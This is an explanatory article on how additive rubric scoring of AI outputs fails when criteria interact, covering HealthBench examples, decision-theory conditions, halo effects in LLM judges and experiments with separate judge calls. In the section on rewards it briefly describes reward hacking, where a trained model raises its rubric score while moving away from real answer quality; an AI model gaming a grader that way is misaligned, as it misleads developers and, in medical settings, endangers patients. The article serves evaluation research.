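# When Rubric-Based Grading of AI Outputs Fails Because Criteria Interact

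## What does a rubric score assume about its criteria?

Rubric-based grading scores a piece of work against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements called criteria. Teachers and examiners have long marked essays and practical exams this way. Developers of AI systems now use the same method on language model outputs, chiefly for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice or research reports. A language model acting as judge marks which criteria an answer meets. A formula then turns those judgments into a single number, which developers use to compare or train models.

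*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four properties that set a rubric apart from a bare score. Its criteria are explicit, they have a stated structure, they divide into "mutually independent units", and a judge can verify each one separately and reproducibly. Independence is the difficult one to achieve, because the value of one good feature in an answer often depends on the others.

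### One medical answer, scored by hand

Much of the research on rubric grading uses HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades responses against them. A newer companion, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built around clinicians' own queries, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

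Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A positive criterion describes something the answer should contain. A negative one, called a penalty criterion, describes a fault, and the answer loses the points if the judge finds that fault. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the criteria (12,218 of 41,180) were penalties for content the answer should avoid.

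*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a case that shows the scoring arithmetic. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia and a large joint bleed has received clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping and the swelling is getting worse. The clinician does not know what to do. An AI medical assistant sold by the researchers' own company recommended fluids and continued factor replacement but did not say to call for help.

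| Criterion | Points | Does it apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with specific dosing | +8 | No, it gives no dose | 0 |

The total is −3. The positive points add up to 25, the most an answer could earn, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12. The scoring code that Ravichandran and colleagues give raises any negative result to zero. But according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official protocol lets a single conversation keep a negative score and limits only the average over all conversations to between zero and one.

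Written generally, for a rubric with m criteria:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight (its points in HealthBench), and s is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives this formula, with the result clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and calls it the standard choice. It is usually called additive scoring, though some papers say "explicit aggregation". Some rubrics phrase a penalty positively ("avoids misinformation") and divide by the sum of all the weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, adds a rule for rubrics made up only of penalties, where the score starts at 1 and penalties lower it. In all these versions, a criterion changes the total by a fixed amount, whatever else the answer gets right or wrong, unless the total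 is clipped.

### From a score to a reward

A rubric score can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. For mathematics or code, a program can determine the reward by checking the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to medicine and science by using rubric scores as the reward. A language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, averaging about seven or eight criteria. The policy, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B), then produced 16 answers to each question, a judge scored all 16, and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) used the scores to update the policy.

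GRPO compares answers within a group by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, usually, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely and the rest less likely. For example, a group might contain four answers to the haemophilia question. The first calls for help at once and mentions fluids, which earns 17 of 25 points, or 0.68. The second calls for help at once but does nothing else on the list, and scores 0.40. The third mentions fluids but calls for help only at the end, so it earns neither the +10 nor the −10 and scores 0.28. The fourth is the answer in the table, with its score raised to 0. The average is 0.34, so the differences are +0.34, +0.06, −0.06 and −0.34.

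A criterion that every answer in the group meets adds the same amount to each score, so it cancels out when the scores are compared and has no effect on what the policy learns. The policy learns only from criteria on which its answers differ, so the score must correctly reflect how much one strength is worth relative to another. If it doesn't, the policy can raise its reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to represent, which researchers call reward hacking.

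Adding up separate verdicts is one of several ways to grade outputs with a judge. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score, from 1 to 10 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. In rubric-free judgment, the judge gives an overall score or picks the better of two answers without a rubric.

### Why grade by list at all

An overall score or a preference leaves little to inspect. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the verdicts on each criterion for two answers show which answer the rubric favours, but a preference does not show which criteria either answer met. A developer can use the verdicts to see that a model repeatedly leaves out doses, and a physician can object to one criterion without discarding the rest of the rubric.

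People do audit rubrics this way. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines, using a language model with manual checks. It found supporting passages for 881 criteria. The guidelines did not address 67 and contradicted 28, which can now be reviewed. Another 150 were not clinical, and 9 concerned points on which the guidelines reported no consensus.

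Correcting a rubric item by item can also lead to disagreements. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan in which a reviewer proposed deleting the criterion "The response has no factually incorrect information", worth +5, because the reviewer judged it redundant and impossible to grade. A second round of review kept it, but the disagreement was at least about a specific criterion.

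Rubrics also seem to help the judge. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made altered versions of them, and had judge models of different sizes score both. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. Each judge gave one overall score, so the result supports writing criteria down but doesn't show whether adding up separate scores for them works.

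### What the sum takes for granted

Decision analysts worked out decades ago when options can be scored on separate criteria and the scores added. They call this work multi-attribute value theory, or multi-attribute utility theory when outcomes are uncertain. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, introduces it with the example of a buyer who rates houses on cost, location, character and size. A rubric uses the same procedure, and Morton insists that the procedure requires preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among some criteria must not depend on the levels of the others.

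Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, state the condition that preferences must meet for a sum of criterion scores to represent them. If two options differ only on some subset of the criteria, a person's preference between them must not reverse when the levels they share on the remaining criteria change. This must hold for every subset. A sum always behaves this way, whatever the weights, because two answers that agree on the remaining criteria earn the same points there, so only their points on the subset affect the comparison.

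Real preferences often break the condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of choosing a main course and a wine. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so there is no right number of points for "red wine". Morton's buyer wants somewhere to exercise, so she would like a park or a swimming pool nearby, but she cares much less about the pool if there is a park.

Morton also offers a practical test: can a person value performance on one criterion without knowing how the option performs on another? A physician asked what a precise dosage is worth in a medical answer would first want to know whether the drug was the right one. An additive scale has to meet further mathematical conditions (with only two criteria, for instance, theorists use a stronger requirement called the Reidemeister condition), but a rubric writer can check this one by thinking through the criteria.

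*ExecRubrics* (2026) states explicitly that the weighted sum assumes criteria contribute "independently and linearly" to the final score. Papers on AI grading more often use "independent" to mean something else. Gunjal and colleagues ask that each criterion be self-contained, so that a judge can assess it in isolation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs rubric writers to make each criterion add new information to the total rather than repeat another. Both requirements are sensible, but neither ensures preferential independence. For example, a judge can check a diagnosis and a dosage separately, and each verdict is informative because an answer can get either one right without the other, but a correct dosage is still worth little if the diagnosis is wrong.

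Adding points also makes them interchangeable. In Morton's account, weights work as exchange rates between criteria. Ten points earned on one criterion can therefore replace ten points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the term "compensation" for when an answer misses a critical criterion but recovers the lost points by satisfying easier ones.

Gunjal and colleagues print an example rubric in which points on other criteria can compensate for a wrong dose. It grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer advises a cautious 150. The positive criteria add up to 22 points: 5 for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, 3 for the calculation steps, 3 for using the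 patient's data and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. An answer loses 1 point if it doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data, interprets the base deficit and recommends all 780 units without mentioning that risk would get 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9 points, a score of 0.41. An answer that says only "give about 150 units over four hours" would get at most 5 points, or 0.23, so it would score lower than the answer that recommends five times the advised dose.

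Zheng and colleagues, who describe HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, propose a threshold instead. Each case in ClinConsensus, their Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 equally weighted criteria. An answer earns one unit for meeting the tenth criterion and one for each after that, but nothing for meeting fewer than ten. Ten is roughly the average number that physicians' written answers met. An answer that meets 15 criteria would score 50% by plain counting, but with the threshold it scores 6 units out of 21, or 29%. The threshold stops an answer from earning credit by meeting only a few criteria. However, any ten criteria are enough to reach it, so the criteria are still interchangeable.

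### Interaction

Two criteria interact when the value of meeting one depends on whether the answer meets the other. A small invented example is enough to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose a physician rates the overall quality of four answers from 0 to 100. The answers differ only in whether the diagnosis is right and whether they give dosage details.

| | No dosage detail | Dosage detail |
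|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 20 | 15 |
| Right diagnosis | 60 | 90 |

Start from the answer with neither, at 20. Getting the diagnosis right adds 40. Adding dosage detail takes away 5, since exact instructions for treating the wrong disease are worse than vague ones. If the two changes were independent, an answer with both would stand at 20 + 40 − 5 = 55. The physician gives it 90. The interaction is the difference, 35 points. In general, for two criteria:

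interaction = quality(both) − quality(only the first) − quality(only the second) + quality(neither)

An interaction of zero means the gains from meeting each criterion alone add up to the gain from meeting them together. The joint gain is larger than that sum if the interaction is positive and smaller if it is negative.

No choice of weights makes an additive score match the physician's ratings. With the four cells counted equally, the least-squares additive fit gives 11.25 to the answer with neither feature, 23.75 to dosage alone, 68.75 to diagnosis alone and 81.25 to both. Every cell is off by 8.75, a quarter of the interaction. The fit also ranks dosage alone above neither, the reverse of the physician's ranking. The physician wants dosage detail when the diagnosis is present and would rather not have it when the diagnosis is missing, but a fixed weight has the same sign in both cases.

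Adding another criterion shows the link to preferential independence. If plain language adds 10 points to any answer, the physician prefers it to dosage detail when the diagnosis is wrong (+10 against −5), but prefers dosage detail when the diagnosis is right (+30 against +10). The trade-off between language and dosage depends on the diagnosis, so whoever sets the weights has to choose which case the rubric will get wrong.

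Some interactions are less serious because they come from the scale used to express quality. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, the length of life multiplied by a factor for its quality. Morton uses this as a plain case where a weighted sum makes no sense, because good health has no value if it lasts no time. For lengths above zero, though, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum that ranks every option the same way. Bouyssou and Pirlot show more generally that additive and multiplicative value functions can represent identical preferences. Someone who needs only a ranking can therefore accept an interaction that disappears under an order-preserving change of scale. The reversal over dosage remains under any such change. GRPO uses the size of score differences as well as their order, so even the milder interactions can matter in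 training.

### Five kinds

Interactions come about in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | One criterion has worth only if the answer meets another | A precise dose helps only if the drug is right |
| Joint requirement | Several criteria have worth only together | A prescription needs drug, dose and interval, and is useless without any of them |
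| Overlap | Two criteria give credit for the same thing | +10 for advising urgent care, −10 for failing to advise it |
| Conflict | Meeting one criterion makes it hard or impossible to meet another | "Answer only yes or no" and "explain the reasons" |
| Contamination inside the judge | The verdict on one criterion shifts with the outcome on another | Fluent writing earns credit for accuracy |

A prerequisite is a one-way dependence. Dosage details are worthless without the right diagnosis, which is still useful on its own. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that additive scoring treats a rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores the dependencies between its items. In a joint requirement, the criteria depend on each other, so the natural fix is to give credit only when all of them are met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this conjunctive grouping.

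A prerequisite is easy to confuse with an overlap because the criteria are related in both cases. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a criterion as redundant if removing it changes only how points are allocated, not what the rubric evaluates. By this test, neither "code compiles" nor "passes tests" is redundant. Code must compile to pass, but plenty of code compiles and still fails, so each check adds information. Deleting a criterion fixes an overlap, but it loses information when one criterion is a prerequisite for the other.

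Some HealthBench criteria clearly overlap. *JHealthBench-L* reports a conversation about leg cramps in which two penalties, of −9 and −10, are the negations of two positive criteria worth +9 and +10, "so one response is scored twice for one behavior". The haemophilia rubric has nearly the same overlap. If that answer had opened with a sentence telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have gained 10 points and avoided a 10-point penalty, raising its total from −3 to 17. The physicians may have wanted emergency advice to count that heavily, but nobody can tell from the points, because no single criterion is worth 20.

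Conflicts can get into a rubric when several people write it. *JHealthBench-L* found contradictory criteria in a HealthBench case on postpartum depression, where the benchmark had merged several physicians' rubrics. The Japanese team resolved the contradiction by switching criteria between positive and negative and adding a numerical limit, while keeping the number of criteria the same. A conflict limits which answers are possible and need not change what any of them is worth. It still belongs with the other interactions because the sum picks a winner using weights that may have been chosen without the conflict in mind. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for not testing whether a rubric identifies a winner.

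### Interactions in quality and interactions in scoring

Prerequisites, joint requirements, overlaps and conflicts come from the task or the wording of the rubric, so they would remain even if the judge made no errors. Contamination is a measurement error in which criterion B influences the judge's verdict on whether the answer meets criterion A. Its best-known form is the halo effect, in which an overall impression makes the separate scores more alike.

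Rubric designers have mostly worked on how criteria are measured. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate request to reduce halo effects and blurring between criteria. They require a written reason for every verdict, but warn that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations. *Does the Citation Matter?* also used a separate request for each criterion.

A rubric score also depends on how the particular judge reads the answer. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared scores for gpt-oss-120b on the same HealthBench rubrics with different judges. The score from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, was 16.3 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as judge, and 27.4 points higher on the benchmark's hard subset. This gap could come from leniency alone, without any interaction between criteria.

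The two sources of error can also offset each other. In the physician example, a rubric that starts from a base of 20 points and adds 40 for the correct diagnosis and 30 for dosage detail reproduces three of the four ratings exactly. The exception is the answer with dosage detail and a wrong diagnosis, which the physician rated 15. A judge that applies each criterion literally gives it 50. A judge subject to a halo effect might also deny the dosage credit because the diagnosis is wrong, and give it 20. An audit of individual verdicts would count that denial as an error, since the answer meets the dosage criterion as written, but the denial reduces the error in the total from 35 points to 5.

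## Does an AI judge score each criterion separately?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that when people rated workers or soldiers on separate qualities, such as intelligence and reliability, the ratings rose and fell together too closely to be separate assessments. Additive scoring treats the verdict on each criterion as a separate observation about the answer, so when there is a halo effect, the total contains less information than that many separate observations would provide.

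### Why correlated scores do not prove halo

An AI judge's scores on different criteria nearly always correlate. Even a perfect judge's scores would correlate somewhat, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so correlation alone doesn't show that the judge is failing to score each criterion separately.

Scores on two criteria can be correlated even when the judge makes no mistakes. In an invented example, half the answers come from a strong model that meets each criterion 90% of the time, and half come from a weak model that meets each 30% of the time. Within each model, whether an answer meets one criterion doesn't affect its chance of meeting the other. Across all the answers, 60% meet each criterion and 45% meet both, compared with the 36% that would meet both if the criteria were unrelated. The correlation between the two scores is 0.375.

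Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defines halo as correlation among a rater's sub-scores "beyond what true ability structure explains". When twelve AI judges scored student essays in that study, the average raw correlation among a judge's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Real differences between the essays account for most of that correlation, so Sunkavalli does not treat these figures as evidence of halo.

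### Criteria and overall verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. In the study, each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The judge gave all six verdicts in one reply, each on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

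Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores. Their first regression gave each criterion a fixed weight. Their second added the square of each score and the product of every pair. The product terms allow for interaction between criteria. For example, conciseness can count for more when the answer is also correct.

| Judge | Variance explained by fixed weights | With squares and products | Unexplained |
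|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

The extra terms added only 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow the rubric they are given. That may be true of the DeepSeek judge, but its prompt could also explain part of the gap. The judge had instructions to consider how much each criterion should matter "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that puts correctness first for a mathematics problem and style first for a poem is following those instructions, yet one set of weights for all 500 requests can't predict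 its verdicts. The small gain from product terms also does not show that the judges ignored interactions, because an interaction that helps on some tasks and hurts on others would largely average out.

Another problem with the DeepSeek figures is that, in the two settings without reasoning, the researchers' software failed to extract about 13% and 17% of that judge's criterion verdicts and recorded them as "no preference".

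Feuer and colleagues also report that scores on different criteria were nearly interchangeable. In one setting, the rank correlation averaged over four judges was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. But the models compared in that setting ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125m would lose on almost every criterion under any judge, much as in the invented example above. Correlations this high also make interactions hard to estimate. If almost none of the answers are correct but long-winded, the data contain little evidence about how much conciseness matters in a correct answer.

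When Feuer and colleagues had judges assess correctness, conciseness or style in isolation, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The researchers take this as a sign that asking for all the scores together did not cause the problems they found. We would also expect similar rankings if the stronger models really were better on every criterion.

Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into ratings for whole models, similar to chess Elo ratings. At that level, fixed weights on the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall rating. Feuer and colleagues warn that the conversion hides how uncertain the underlying judgments are. The overall verdicts on individual answers were far from a weighted sum of the criteria, but a developer who looks only at the final ratings would think they were one.

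All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the judges developers use at the end of 2026.

### Halo in essay marking

Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, uses newer judges and a better measure. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The main part covers 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, whose markers score five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Each of the 12 judges scored every essay three times, giving all five sub-scores in one reply.

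To separate halo from real quality, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that estimates how good each essay is, how harsh each judge is and how hard each competency is. These estimates give an expected score for every verdict, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected one. For example, if a judge's expected score for an essay is 120 on every competency but it gives 160 on all five, its residuals for that essay are all 40. If a judge's residuals move together like this across many essays, a general impression is probably influencing its separate scores.

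The average correlation between residuals was 0.264. Across judges, it ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Some of this correlation may come from the essays rather than the judges, because the statistical model gives each essay a single level of quality. For instance, two competencies that both depend on grammar could have correlated residuals even if the judge scored them separately.

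An additive score depends on errors in different verdicts partly cancelling out, and halo makes them cancel less. For m equally weighted criteria whose errors have the same size and an average correlation r, the variance of the total error is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent errors. With five criteria and r = 0.264, that factor is 2.06. The typical error in the total is then about 43% larger than with independent errors, and adding more criteria does not solve the problem.

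Sunkavalli found that the median AI judge showed less halo than trained human markers when both scored the same traits on the same English-language essays. The study used two sets of essays and analyzed the people and judges together in one statistical model for each set. On one set, the median judge had a residual correlation of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher human figure on either set. An earlier comparison by Sunkavalli had found more halo in the AI judges, but the people and the judges had scored different essays against different criteria. In that comparison, one pair of human markers had residual correlations between 0.00 and 0.07, and another pair had 0.26. The AI average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 fixed in advance.

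The human figures rose even though the human scores had not changed, because adding the AI judges to the model changed the expected scores and therefore the residuals. This also means that halo figures can't be compared between studies that used different essays or a different mix of raters. Sunkavalli regards the comparison with people as unresolved for this reason, and acknowledges ordering the second check only after the first had gone against the judges.

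In the same audit, Sunkavalli tested a remedy by asking the six cheapest judges to score each competency in a separate call. The median residual correlation on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. By the formula above, the typical error in a five-criterion total would shrink by about 14% if the errors in individual verdicts stayed the same size. The test was exploratory and not pre-registered, but it compares each judge with itself, so it avoids most of the difficulties of the human comparison.

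Differences in harshness between judges were a larger fault in the audit than halo. On the same essays, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000, although all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Harshness that lowers every answer's score by the same amount cancels out when one judge compares answers, as in GRPO, but halo does not because it shifts some answers' scores more than others.

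### Distinctions inside the judge

A judge can give overlapping scores because it does not distinguish the criteria, or because it does but loses the distinction when it produces a score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, for evidence of which happens. The models scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate call for each criterion. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated every summary. The experts had distinguished the four criteria, while the crowd workers had scored them almost interchangeably.

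Haldar and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that are each active only some of the time. For each criterion, they selected the features that were active disproportionately often either on summaries the experts had rated well or on those they had rated badly. They found between 42 and 87 such features per criterion near the network's output. They conclude that each criterion has its own set of features and that the judges distinguish between criteria.

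The sets also share many features. For Gemma 3, the four sets have 282 entries in total but only 140 different features, so each feature belongs to about two sets on average. Some sharing is reasonable, since a garbled summary is likely to be both incoherent and hard to read.

The reported scores sometimes failed to reflect this internal information. On fluency, Gemma 3's scores agreed with the experts less often than chance would produce (−0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while a simple classifier that used only the model's fluency features reached 0.56. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were −0.11 and 0.60. The researchers suspect the cause was their own fluency rubric, which penalised formatting problems in a dataset where every summary is in lower case, so halo is probably not the explanation. Unlike the judge, the classifier learned from expert ratings, and it may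 also have picked up clues about which system wrote a summary. The experiment is still good evidence against the strongest reading of Feuer and colleagues' correlations, which is that a judge has only one notion of quality and applies it under different names.

### All the criteria in one call

A language model generates its reply one piece at a time, with everything it has already written as input. So when an AI judge scores several criteria in one reply, its verdict on the first can influence its verdict on the second. A developer can avoid this by sending each criterion in a separate call.

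Even the order of the criteria in the prompt affects an AI judge's scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) asked six open-weight judges to score 96 stories on six criteria and 400 summaries on four, with all the criteria in one prompt. They rotated the list so that every criterion appeared equally often in every position. A judge that scored each criterion separately would give it the same score regardless of its position. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset, and the largest difference was 0.80.

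A position effect differs from halo because a judge might give lower scores towards the end of a list whatever it had decided earlier. Xu and colleagues reduced the effect by averaging scores over different orders, and random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Balanced orders significantly improved agreement with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. Averaging should cancel position effects, but the criteria remain together in one prompt, so one verdict can still influence the next.

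Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, tested more directly whether a judge's verdict on one criterion influences its verdicts on others. They collected pairs of answers to questions about images, and three annotators compared each pair on one criterion at a time. In 315 of the benchmark's 425 pairs, people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other answer on others. These pairs are useful for detecting a halo effect because a judge with a strong general preference will pick the same winner on every criterion.

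The researchers ran four judges with a separate call for each criterion, and again with all the criteria in one prompt that told the judge to analyse each one independently. In the table below, the figure before each arrow is from separate calls and the figure after it is from the joint prompt. "Different winners" is the share of conflicting cases in which the judge did not pick the same answer on every criterion. "Both right" is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge matched people on both.

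| Judge | Task | Different winners (%) | Both right (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Open-ended | 66.0 → 38.8 | 44.9 → 26.4 | 69.6 → 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 84.4 → 58.7 | 55.2 → 34.5 | 69.8 → 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | Open-ended | 62.6 → 60.7 | 38.5 → 43.5 | 68.5 → 70.4 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 78.9 → 82.6 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 77.4 → 79.6 |
| o4-mini | Open-ended | 64.6 → 58.7 | 43.1 → 40.1 | 69.7 → 68.8 |
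| o4-mini | Reasoning | 83.5 → 77.1 | 65.8 → 55.9 | 80.9 → 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open-ended | 66.5 → 62.6 | 37.9 → 41.1 | 63.7 → 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 75.9 → 56.9 | 52.3 → 40.2 | 73.1 → 71.0 |

In seven of the eight rows, the joint prompt made judges more likely to prefer the same answer on every criterion. For example, a user asked for the age of a man in a picture, as a single ten-year bracket, and a description of his hair. The first answer put him in his 30s but invented details about his "period attire". The second answer stuck to the picture but gave his age as "late 30s to early 40s". People preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, and o4-mini agreed on both when it received the criteria separately. With the joint prompt, it criticised the second answer's age range under completeness, then repeated the criticism under factual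 accuracy and preferred the first answer on both.

The "both right" column is a better guide to quality than the share of different winners alone, because random verdicts also disagree with each other. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three criteria would name different winners 75% of the time, but would score only 25% in the "both right" column. The joint prompt lowered that score in five rows and raised it in three. It reduced GPT-4o almost to the level of coin tosses on open-ended questions, but made GPT-5 more accurate on both types of task. Perhaps a stronger judge can use the full list to work out what belongs under which criterion, though with four judges this is a guess.

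Judging each criterion in a separate call did not remove the problem either. On open-ended questions, each of the four judges still chose the same answer on every criterion in 34% to 37% of the cases where people were divided. A judge that receives only one criterion still reads the whole answer and can form a general impression of it.

### Does it matter for accuracy?

The largest recent comparison found little difference in accuracy between judging each criterion in a separate call and judging the whole rubric in a single call. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion. These came from seven benchmarks with human labels, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Each judge graded all the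 combinations with both methods and returned one verdict per criterion each time.

Testing three judges on nine panels gave 27 comparisons between whole-rubric calls and separate calls. In 16 of them, the two methods were equally accurate to within five percentage points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference. Whole-rubric calls were better for Luna and Gemini on essays by learners of English, by about six points each. Separate calls were better for Luna on long answers to general questions (5.3 points) and for Gemini on assistant replies (4.5 points). Only the two essay differences remained significant after the main correction for the number of comparisons.

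Those essay gains may have little to do with whether the judge scored each criterion separately. Both judges had been scoring the essays too low, and their scores rose closer to the human level when they were given the whole rubric. The gains were also uneven, as Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

Switching methods did change individual verdicts: 24.3% of them for Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Some of these changes are random, so Rao and Callison-Burch repeated about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests. On that sample, switching methods changed more verdicts than repeating the same request did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so the extra changes must have included about as many improvements as mistakes.

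This result is compatible with Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls halve halo. Accuracy measures how many verdicts match the human label, while halo is the tendency for errors on the same answer to go in the same direction. A judge can make the same number of errors in both conditions but have them cluster on particular answers in only one. Human labels can also contain halo, and a judge with a similar halo would then match them more often.

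Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, which weakens the cost objection to them. Rao and Callison-Burch think the main reason is that most of a judge's work is writing about each criterion, which both methods require.

### What separate calls cannot restore

Scoring each criterion in a separate call helps the AI judge assess each one on its own. But the value of meeting one criterion can depend on whether the answer meets another. An additive score can reflect that dependence only if the judge considers the other criteria when scoring each one, and separate calls prevent this.

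The physician example from the previous section, with its rubric of 20 points plus 40 for the right diagnosis and 30 for dosage detail, shows why. Suppose the judge never gives dosage credit to an answer without dosage detail. When the detail is present, it gives the credit with probability a if the diagnosis is right and probability b if it is wrong. The average interaction in the resulting scores is then:

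(60 + 30a) − 60 − (20 + 30b) + 20 = 30(a − b)

For a judge with some halo effect, a might be 0.9 and b might be 0.6, which gives an interaction of 9 points, compared with 35 in the physician's ratings. If separate calls work perfectly, a and b both become 1 and the interaction in the scores falls to zero. Every verdict is then correct, but the score doesn't reflect how dosage depends on diagnosis.

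Keeping the halo for the sake of those 9 points would be a mistake, because the same judge would probably also withhold credit for plain language when the diagnosis is wrong, although the physician values plain language equally in every answer. With 10 points for plain language and the same two probabilities, the scores would contain a 3-point interaction that shouldn't exist. Halo follows the judge's general impression, so it doesn't affect only the criteria that really depend on each other. It also can't produce the full 35 points, because a − b is at most 1 and the formula therefore gives at most 30; withholding credit can't make dosage detail count against an answer.

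A rubric writer who wants credit for the dosage to depend on the diagnosis has to write that condition into the criterion or the scoring formula. Accurate separate verdicts then matter more, because a wrong verdict on the diagnosis would also determine whether the dosage counts.

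## Can a rubric name a winner when its criteria conflict?

A judge can score every criterion correctly and still have no basis for saying which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gives the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria but does not specify how much each one counts.

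| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score of A** | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Score of B** | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

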